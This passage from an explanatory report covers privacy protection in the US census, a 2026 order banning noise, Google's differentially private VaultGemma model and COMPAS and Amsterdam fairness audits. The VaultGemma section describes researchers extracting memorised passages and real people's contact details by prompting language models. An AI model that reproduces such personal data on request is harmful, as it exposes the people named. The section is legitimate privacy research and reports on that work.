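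The reply largely succeeds, although on a smaller scale than first announced, about 1% of the population rather than 17%. The attacker must also start with a list of names, addresses and ages. But the law protects each individual, and the people most exposed were those who stood out where they lived.

### Noise in the 2020 counts

The Bureau announced in 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census, and it asked users which figures they needed. Officials expected people to welcome the openness, but in boyd and Sarathy's words, "all hell broke loose". Many users could not believe the Bureau meant to alter its data, and seemed not to know it had been doing so for decades.

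The noise changed the detailed counts used for redistricting, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) explains in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. It did not change the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress. The Bureau added random amounts to counts at each level of geography, then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the blocks added up to their county. The adjustment is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy protection, but it introduces errors of its own. Raising negative counts to zero makes small groups look bigger on average, and because the totals have to agree, it makes larger groups look smaller by the same amount.

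Redistricting experts had practical complaints. In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), Kenny and colleagues tested trial versions of the method on 2010 data. They concluded that the noise would prevent states from accurately drawing districts of equal population, and that the errors varied with an area's racial and partisan make-up. They also predicted individual voters' race from names and addresses as accurately with the noisy data as with the original, which they took as evidence that the method did not always protect privacy. A voter whose race a campaign has guessed correctly may agree, but the prediction does not violate the definition of differential privacy, because it relies on general patterns in names and neighbourhoods.

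Campaign Legal Center (2021), a voting-rights group, raised concerns about redistricting in May 2021. Alabama had sued in March to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, and a court dismissed the case in September.

The Bureau responded to the criticism by raising the privacy budget, $\varepsilon$. Its trial data had used 4.5 and later 12.2. In June 2021 it settled on 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. At that level, an attacker's odds can in the worst case grow by a factor of about 330 million, which is close to the population of the United States, so odds of 1 in 330 million could become even odds.

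That is close to worthless as a guarantee. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines (2026) says the Bureau compared several ways of stopping the reconstruction attack and chose the one that kept the statistics most useful, rather than aiming for a strong provable guarantee. If so, the protection in the 2020 data rests mainly on tests against known attacks, which cannot rule out a better attack.

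The definition was still useful to the Bureau. Officials could publish the method in full, since random noise protects people even when an attacker knows how it was generated, and they could keep one running total of the privacy loss from all the tables. The openness caused political problems because the figures were less accurate than in 2010 and, as Desfontaines points out, the inaccuracy was now impossible to ignore. He adds that some demographers had routinely reconstructed individual records from the old tables and could no longer do so.

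The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) treated confidentiality as an important objective that should not override the public's need for useful data. The parties to the dispute accept a trade-off between confidentiality and accuracy but disagree about how much accuracy to give up.

### The order of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, signed order DAO 216-26. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish. It sorts methods of protection into three groups. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which makes figures less detailed by rounding them, grouping them or giving ranges. They may use suppression, which withholds figures, only as a last resort. They may no longer use noise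 infusion, which adds random values.

The order makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective" and leaves the confidentiality laws in place, but it does not define an acceptable risk of disclosure. Like the old rule about removing names, it specifies which methods an agency must use but not what they have to achieve.

Its supporters' main argument is about trust. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told statisticians in August that the order means the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected" (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). Officials at the same session argued that users can see where an agency has grouped or withheld figures and can allow for it. BEA, which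 had been about to add noise to its own statistics, now uses grouping and rounding instead. It says this lets it publish more data while still protecting the companies it surveys.

The argument about visibility works well against swapping, because the details of swapping were secret. It is weaker against differential privacy, because the Bureau published the distribution of the noise and a statistician could calculate the likely error. The argument about accuracy depends on whether one counts the figures that go unpublished. Without noise, every figure the Bureau publishes can be true, but it can publish fewer of them, and accuracy does not improve for the towns left out.

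Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, argues against the order in *An American privacy emergency*, which other leading researchers co-signed. They say the order confines the agencies to techniques from the early 1970s, which were adequate for national totals but failed for detailed data on small places and industries. Besides differential privacy, the ban covers swapping and the noise that has protected the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of local employment statistics, since 2002. The researchers predict less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both.

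Dwork and the co-signers also say that political interest drove the order and that the department bypassed legally required procedures. They quote an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director, complains that under differential privacy, even with a citizenship question on the census, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Dwork and the co-signers answer that the law requires exactly this. The quotation shows what one group of supporters wanted, but the order does not mention citizenship. Bureau officials denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). But by October, Vought's office was reviewing a proposal to add a citizenship question to the 2030 census, as Hardy (2026) notes in *Counted*.

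### Four firms and five totals

Dwork and the co-signers' technical argument is easier to check. It builds on an example from *A new threat to economic data*, an article by the economist Nathan Goldschlag published by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn how many the other employs. If it has more and the Bureau withholds the total as a precaution, someone considering opening a brewery has to decide without it.

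Dwork and the co-signers add a case in which grouping firms together also fails. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly traded. To avoid publishing a figure for any single firm, the Bureau releases five totals, each covering two firms. The staff numbers here are invented.

| Total | Firms covered | Employees |
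|---|---|---|
| A | Both firms in North Bend | 42 |
| B | Both firms in South Bend | 53 |
| C | Both breweries | 75 |
| D | Both bottlers | 20 |
| E | Both publicly owned firms | 38 |

Totals C and E both include the North Bend brewery. Adding them counts that brewery twice and each of the South Bend firms once, so subtracting B leaves twice the brewery's staff:

$$\frac{C + E - B}{2} = \frac{75 + 38 - 53}{2} = 30$$

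Subtraction then shows that the North Bend bottler has 12 workers, the South Bend brewery has 45 and the South Bend bottler has 8. A reader who knows nothing else about the firms can therefore work out how many workers each of the four has.

The first four totals would not have been enough to work out the staff numbers, because staff of 31, 11, 44 and 9 would produce the same A, B, C and D. Adding the fifth total reveals every number, although on its own it looks as harmless as the rest. To prevent this, the Bureau has to check each new total against all the others it has published, and it publishes billions. The reconstruction of the 2010 census was the same calculation on a much larger scale.

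Rounding helps somewhat. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, a reader could work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 28 and 36 workers. The order leaves lawyers to decide whether a range that narrow "identifies" the firm's data. If the Bureau instead added random noise to each total, the same calculation would give 30 plus a random error, and the Bureau could set the likely size of that error in advance.

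### What has happened since

The Bureau has read the ban broadly. Under guidance issued on July 31, swapping counts as noise, and so does synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) when an agency uses it as the final layer of protection. Random rounding may still be used for some products after a review, but not for the 2030 census. The boundary seems rather arbitrary, since randomly rounding a 7 to 5 or 10 also adds a random value to it.

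The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey (ACS), the Bureau's large yearly survey of incomes, housing and other subjects. On August 4 the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year results because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, protested to the Commerce Secretary about an "indefinite delay". The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in 2027 and to bring the ACS into full compliance by 2029.

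Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Hart, who attended the August session with the Bureau's leaders, reports that they assured attendees they are not discontinuing any statistical products. Talking Points Memo, relying on other attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed they would pull entire data sets. Both accounts could be roughly right if a survey keeps its name but loses many of its tables for small places. Hart expects less detail for small areas and small groups. Michael Hawes, the Bureau official who chaired the session, said there would be unavoidable consequences.

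Hart also notes that the Bureau has yet to say how it will measure the risk of disclosure now that it has given up formal privacy accounting. Hawes called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision", and Hart pointed out that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of $\varepsilon$ as a technical matter. Both are right, but $\varepsilon$ was at least a published number that outsiders could criticize, and they did. Somebody will now have to decide how coarse the published data must be, and so far critics have no comparable number to dispute.

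### A language model trained with noise

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including people's contact details. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model it had trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has one billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *VaultGemma*.

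Training normally takes a batch of text, computes how each piece would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Google's team capped the change that any one sequence of 1,024 tokens could cause. The cap fixes the sensitivity, as the cap on incomes does for a sum of incomes. They then added random noise to each update and repeated the process 100,000 times with randomly drawn batches of about 518,000 sequences, so any given sequence was missing from almost every batch. Adding up the leakage over all the steps gave $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence.

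With that $\varepsilon$, someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data can raise that estimate to at most about 7%, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. This is far stricter than the census setting. However, $\delta$ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of sequences, and it is roughly equal to that, since the 13 trillion tokens of training text make about 13 billion sequences. This is more a weakness in the stated guarantee than in the model, because noisy training leaks information gradually rather than exposing a whole record at once.

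The noise made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, answered 40%, and the larger version of GPT-2, from 2019, answered 6%. Google's team estimated that VaultGemma was roughly five years behind ordinary models overall.

To test the protection, VaultGemma's developers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted both exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the tokens differed. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, though every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

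Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that the samples made the test too easy. Most text in a random sample is text the model has seen only once, which models seldom memorise. They used the same test, with a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation, but chose passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept only passages whose opening has a single continuation in the Pile, and excluded repetitive ones. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the 14,460 passages exactly. The figure was 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained by a similar recipe, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is closer to VaultGemma in size.

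### Why both results fit the guarantee

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If five sequences contain the same passage, removing one leaves four from which the model can still learn it. As with a household of five, the budgets add up, so removing all five can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to

$$e^{5\varepsilon} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

Leaving $\delta$ aside, the guarantee allows a factor of about 7 for a single sequence. It does not prevent a model from memorising a passage that appears many times in its training data.

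In a Google blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Google's team also repeated some documents in training, because it drew more heavily on its better sources and could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence, so a page that exists in one place online could have up to seven times the stated privacy budget. Most documents appeared fewer than three times.

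Google's result describes typical text, while the later one describes repeated text. The later result is also less certain. Diwan and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not confirm whether it contained any of their passages, or how often. A model can also complete a passage that was not in its training data if the wording is predictable enough, as with a standard software licence. And VaultGemma may have scored lower partly because it is a weaker model than the others and worse at predicting text in general.

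In one example, given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, VaultGemma produced the second half exactly. The second half can't be guessed from the first, so the hash must have been in the training data. Results on longer passages also suggest that the noise helped. When Diwan and colleagues asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, the rate fell to 4.3% for VaultGemma and 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma's rate was about 45% lower than Gemma 2 2B's at 75 tokens, compared with about 30% lower at 50.

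They tried a second attack, with 200 short prompts that asked for the phone number, email or postal address of someone with a common first name. Two answers contained real people's details, which a web search confirmed. One of those people worked for a London council. This shows little about memorisation. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the details were in the training data, and because the first names are common, some answers may match a real person by chance.

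Google could have protected all of a user's data instead of each sequence, which Sinha and McKenna say would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom. On the open web it usually isn't clear, since other people write about Alice too. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 can therefore give strong protection to one sequence but very weak protection to a person whose information appears in many.

### What the flow of information leaves out

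Cyffers brings in contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which can be used to describe the concerns that remain. Under this theory, a flow of information should follow the norms of the setting it came from, and changing any one of the flow's five elements (listed in the table below) can break those norms. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but sending the same results to the patient's employer would be a violation, even though only the recipient has changed.

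According to boyd and Sarathy, privacy advocates discovered after the 2000 census that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security special tables on Arab Americans.

| Element | Filling in the census | The special tables |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A household | The Census Bureau |
| Subject | The people who live there | Arab Americans as a group |
| Recipient | The Census Bureau | The Department of Homeland Security |
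| Type of information | Each person's ancestry | Counts of people by ancestry |
| Condition | Confidential, for statistics only | For a security agency's use |

Differential privacy would have made almost no difference here. Noise might have changed a count of 1,000 to 1,003, which is just as useful to a security agency. No individual's record would have affected the tables much, so they would have met the definition. The people who objected were worried about who received the figures and why. The definition doesn't cover either of these, or what an agency does with the raw records. Officials used census data in the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and noise in the published tables could not have prevented that.

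When a language model's differential privacy guarantee applies to each training sequence, it gives less protection to facts that appear in many sequences. But how often a fact appears online is a poor guide to whether its subject wants it there. Suppose harassers post a woman's home address on fifty websites. The address is then in at least fifty training sequences, so the guarantee protects it very little, even though every post broke the condition under which she had shared it. The same guarantee fully covers a recipe that someone published once and hoped everyone would copy.

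Contextual integrity has the opposite weakness, because it gives an auditor nothing to calculate or test. People also disagree about the norms it relies on. Vought's organisation and Dwork's co-signers, for example, would disagree about whether anyone should be able to learn a respondent's citizenship from the census. An agency can use the theory to decide which flows of information to allow, but it still needs a way to measure how much a published table reveals.

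## Fairness: the COMPAS and Amsterdam risk scores

Privacy researchers mostly share one definition and argue about how strict to make it, whereas fairness researchers have proposed dozens of exact definitions. An auditor can check many of these using a small table of counts, but a system that is fair by one definition can be unfair by another. Many people first learned this in 2016 from a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

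### Two readings of the same table

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail. COMPAS turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) used the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 and checked which pretrial defendants had a new arrest within two years. It treated any score above low as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend.

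| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795), compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black defendants.

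Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, answered in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates and that COMPAS was equally accurate for both. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe wanted to compare people who had received the same prediction. Among those COMPAS had flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same risk for both groups.

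Both sets of percentages are correct. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and counted how many of them COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe started with the people COMPAS had flagged and counted how many of them reoffended.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly infers from likelihood ratios that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged black one. These ratios measure how much a flag multiplies the odds that someone will reoffend, and they were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. But white defendants started from lower odds, and by ProPublica's own counts 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged black defendants. The reply is more convincing on Northpointe's complaint that medium scores should not count as flags. When the reporters counted only high scores, the disparity grew,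 and black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged.

### Five definitions

Let $Y = 1$ if a person reoffends and $0$ if not, and let $F = 1$ if the system flags them and $0$ if not. Let $S$ be their score and $G$ their group. Each definition in the table requires one quantity to be the same for every group $g$.

| Definition | Quantity that must be equal | Black defendants | White defendants |
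|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g)$ for every score $s$ | Roughly equal to white | Roughly equal to black |
| Equal precision: flags are right equally often | $P(Y=1 \mid F=1, G=g)$ | 63% | 59% |
| Equal false positive rates: people who do not reoffend are equally likely to have a flag | $P(F=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$ | 45% | 23% |
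| Equal false negative rates: people who reoffend are equally likely to have no flag | $P(F=0 \mid Y=1, G=g)$ | 28% | 48% |
| Demographic parity: the system flags the same share of each group | $P(F=1 \mid G=g)$ | 59% | 35% |

A calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups. If most flagged members of one group score 10 and most flagged members of another score 5, the flags will be right more often in the first group. For COMPAS, calibration and equal precision both roughly held. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed this on the same data and found that the error rates differed at every possible cut-off.

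She also set aside demographic parity. It may suit hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy might call for equal proportions, but she thought it was hard to justify for predicting crime. To equalize flag rates, COMPAS would have to flag more white defendants or fewer black ones, regardless of their histories.

Whether a score is fair depends on which groups are compared, as well as on the definition of fairness. Among defendants with high COMPAS scores, ProPublica estimated that 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years. COMPAS was therefore unfair to women by the standard that its developer, Northpointe, defended for race, because the same label meant a lower risk for women than for men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

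### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that an equation connects the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the precision of flags (PPV, for positive predictive value) and the base rate $p$. Take a group of $N$ people. Of these, $pN$ will reoffend, and the system flags all but a share FNR of them, so the number of correct flags is

$$TP = pN(1 - \text{FNR})$$

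Every correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones on average. If precision is 0.6, for example, there are two false flags for every three correct ones. The number of false flags is therefore

$$FP = pN(1 - \text{FNR}) \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

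Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%. The system has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| False flags | 200 | 80 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flags are equally likely to be correct in the two groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same precision it also has more false ones, and these are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. Even if the reoffending base rates were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 40% and 33%.

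A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. One option is to miss more reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova calculated that giving black defendants the same false positive rate and precision as white defendants would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. Another is to let precision differ. If both example groups had a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 40%, flags would be right 71% of the time in group A and 38% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take flags less seriously in group B.

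Chouldechova preferred unequal precision, at least in some cases, and noted that a designer can produce it by setting a different cut-off for each group. In the COMPAS data, small departures from equal precision allowed a wide range of error rates. She was concerned about what happens to people after they are flagged. If courts jailed every flagged defendant for 12 months and no one else, the COMPAS error rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If a flag led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour black defendants.

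### The general theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict remains even if a system gives judges only the scores, without cut-offs. They looked at scores that state a probability and set three conditions. First, the scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Second, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must hold for people who do not reoffend.

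The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of people who will not reoffend and $y$ the average score of people who will. In a calibrated group the average score overall equals the base rate, so

$$p = (1-p)x + py \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(1-y) = (1-p)x$$

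If $x$ is 0, then $y$ must be 1, and the score predicts perfectly. Otherwise, $p/(1-p)$ must equal $x/(1-y)$, so two groups with the same $x$ and $y$ have the same $p$. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and reoffenders in both have an average score of 0.7. People who do not reoffend then have an average score of 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second.

A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't ensure it. Giving everybody the same score can then meet them, but such a score is useless. The theorem also applies to probabilities that a judge estimates without a computer.

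One could keep calibration and require only one error rate, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that this is possible, but no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. A court that used such a system would discard information about some randomly chosen defendants to make the error rate equal.

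### What the theorem leaves open

These results show that several exact properties, all of which people call fairness, cannot all hold at once in most real populations. They don't show that fairness is incoherent, as some readers conclude. Carnap's two readings of "confirmation" were a similar case, and nobody concluded that evidence was meaningless. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores is open to a reasonable charge of bias, and they don't recommend which condition to drop. A developer can't use the theorem as a general defence, since a bad score may fail every definition, including ones it could easily have met.

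The conflict is also smaller when the system predicts more accurately. If precision in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and the false negative rate stayed at 0.4, the false positive rates would fall from 40% and 10% to about 7% and 2%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 5, and neither group would be worse off. Designers may therefore do more for fairness by finding better information than by choosing between definitions, though better information for predicting human behaviour may not exist.

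The theorem takes the base rates as given, but for COMPAS they are questionable because the data record arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other, so the recorded base rates are 40% and 20%. A score calibrated to arrests would then rate the first group as twice as risky on average, and no audit based on arrests would reveal the error. This is a failure of construct validity, which none of the five definitions can detect.

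*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters' data set also contained too large a share of reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, would fall from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stayed the same. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than the precision figures that Northpointe relied on.

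### Amsterdam chooses a definition

Courts were already using COMPAS when journalists and researchers disputed its fairness, but Amsterdam had a chance to choose a definition of fairness before using its system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because that year the public learned that the national government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city took expert advice, tested for bias and consulted a council that included welfare recipients.

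Smart Check used 15 input features, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. If the risk score exceeded 0.56, the model marked the application for investigation. Staff made the final decision, but during an investigation they could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so being investigated was a burden even if staff found nothing.

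The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in this data. Staff had used their own judgement to decide which applications were "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. And more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people.

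The city calculated several measures of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

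As with COMPAS, which group the model disadvantaged depends on the measure. The false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, was higher for Dutch applicants, but the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate was too concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, whereas the false positive rate covers only applicants with nothing to investigate. The figures in the table imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data had applications worth investigating. A model could therefore meet the city's definition exactly, with a false positive share of 13.7% for both groups, and still flag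 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city first tested the model in 2022 on applications from the previous year. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also biased against men. Amsterdam then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

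To correct the model, the designers reweighted the training cases. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the opposite. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants had the label. Counting each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter gives each group a weighted total of 50. With matching adjustments to the unlabelled cases, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on features associated with nationality.

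On the test data, the correction nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Its false positive rate was already higher for full-time parents than for other people, and that gap widened. The city had tried to correct only for nationality and had not examined parenthood.

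Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That claim is stronger than what the theorems prove. They rule out satisfying all the definitions at once, but still allow improvement on several together. In the first model, non-Dutch applicants had a higher flag rate and a higher false positive rate than Dutch applicants, so wrongly flagging fewer of them would have narrowed both gaps.

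In mid-2023 the city ran a pilot in which the reweighted model scored nearly 1,600 live applications.

| Stage | Groups with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, 2022 test | Men, non-Dutch and especially non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted model, same test data | Men, parents; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

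The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It sent more people for investigation than before, although the aim had been to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which the city could have fixed, but the reversal in bias is harder to explain.

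Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes identically. The evidence is also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials and received only totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But both the city and the journalists found the reversal.

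Amsterdam had shown that its model met the chosen definition of fairness on one set of applications. This did not guarantee that the model would meet it on the next set, because a fairness measure depends on both the model and the population. A differential privacy guarantee would not have failed in this way, because it is a property of the computation and holds for any data.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased algorithm. The project's manager wanted another year or so of testing but could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

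### Who should choose

The journalists who examined Smart Check say that choosing a definition of fairness is a question of values and context, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A council can use mathematics to compare the consequences of each option, but whether an unnecessary investigation of one person is worse than a missed fraud by another, and who should bear the errors, are value judgments. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's council, complained that the city's many protocols had obscured such questions, and told the reporters that politics and ethics are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

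Her complaint was partly about procedure. The city council learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work, and nobody asked it to vote. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. It still rejected the project in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that adjusting the error rates could not have resolved.

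One argument for defining fairness explicitly is that it makes a political choice visible, so people can dispute it. Because Amsterdam wrote down "false positive share", an outsider can work out what that standard would mean for honest migrants and object. The city's caseworkers had never had to state a standard, and their bias came to light only when the city tested them against the one it had written for the algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by stopping the pilot, the city chose a process with known biases.

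This reply is correct but incomplete, because people can only challenge a definition if they hear about it in time and have the power to change it. An official measure of fairness can also end a discussion too early. After the reweighting, the project's manager said the team could continue "because it was fair". The city's Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness* still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, although it also lists the model as out of use.

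Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fairness for each group separately may not carry over to combinations of groups. For example, suppose that a model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch men, 20% of Dutch women, 20% of migrant men and 10% of migrant women. If the four groups are equal in size, the rate is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike, so testing by sex and then by nationality would show no disparity. Budgets in differential privacy add up, but fairness measures have no comparable rule, so an auditor has to check each combination, and the groups soon become too small for reliable statistics.

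### Group measures and the law

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights commissioned a study of how far such measures capture discrimination in the legal sense. For that study, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) reviewed the methods and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All 14 looked at how often their systems selected each group and, where they could, at error rates. She concludes that these measures overlap with the legal test but can never replace it.

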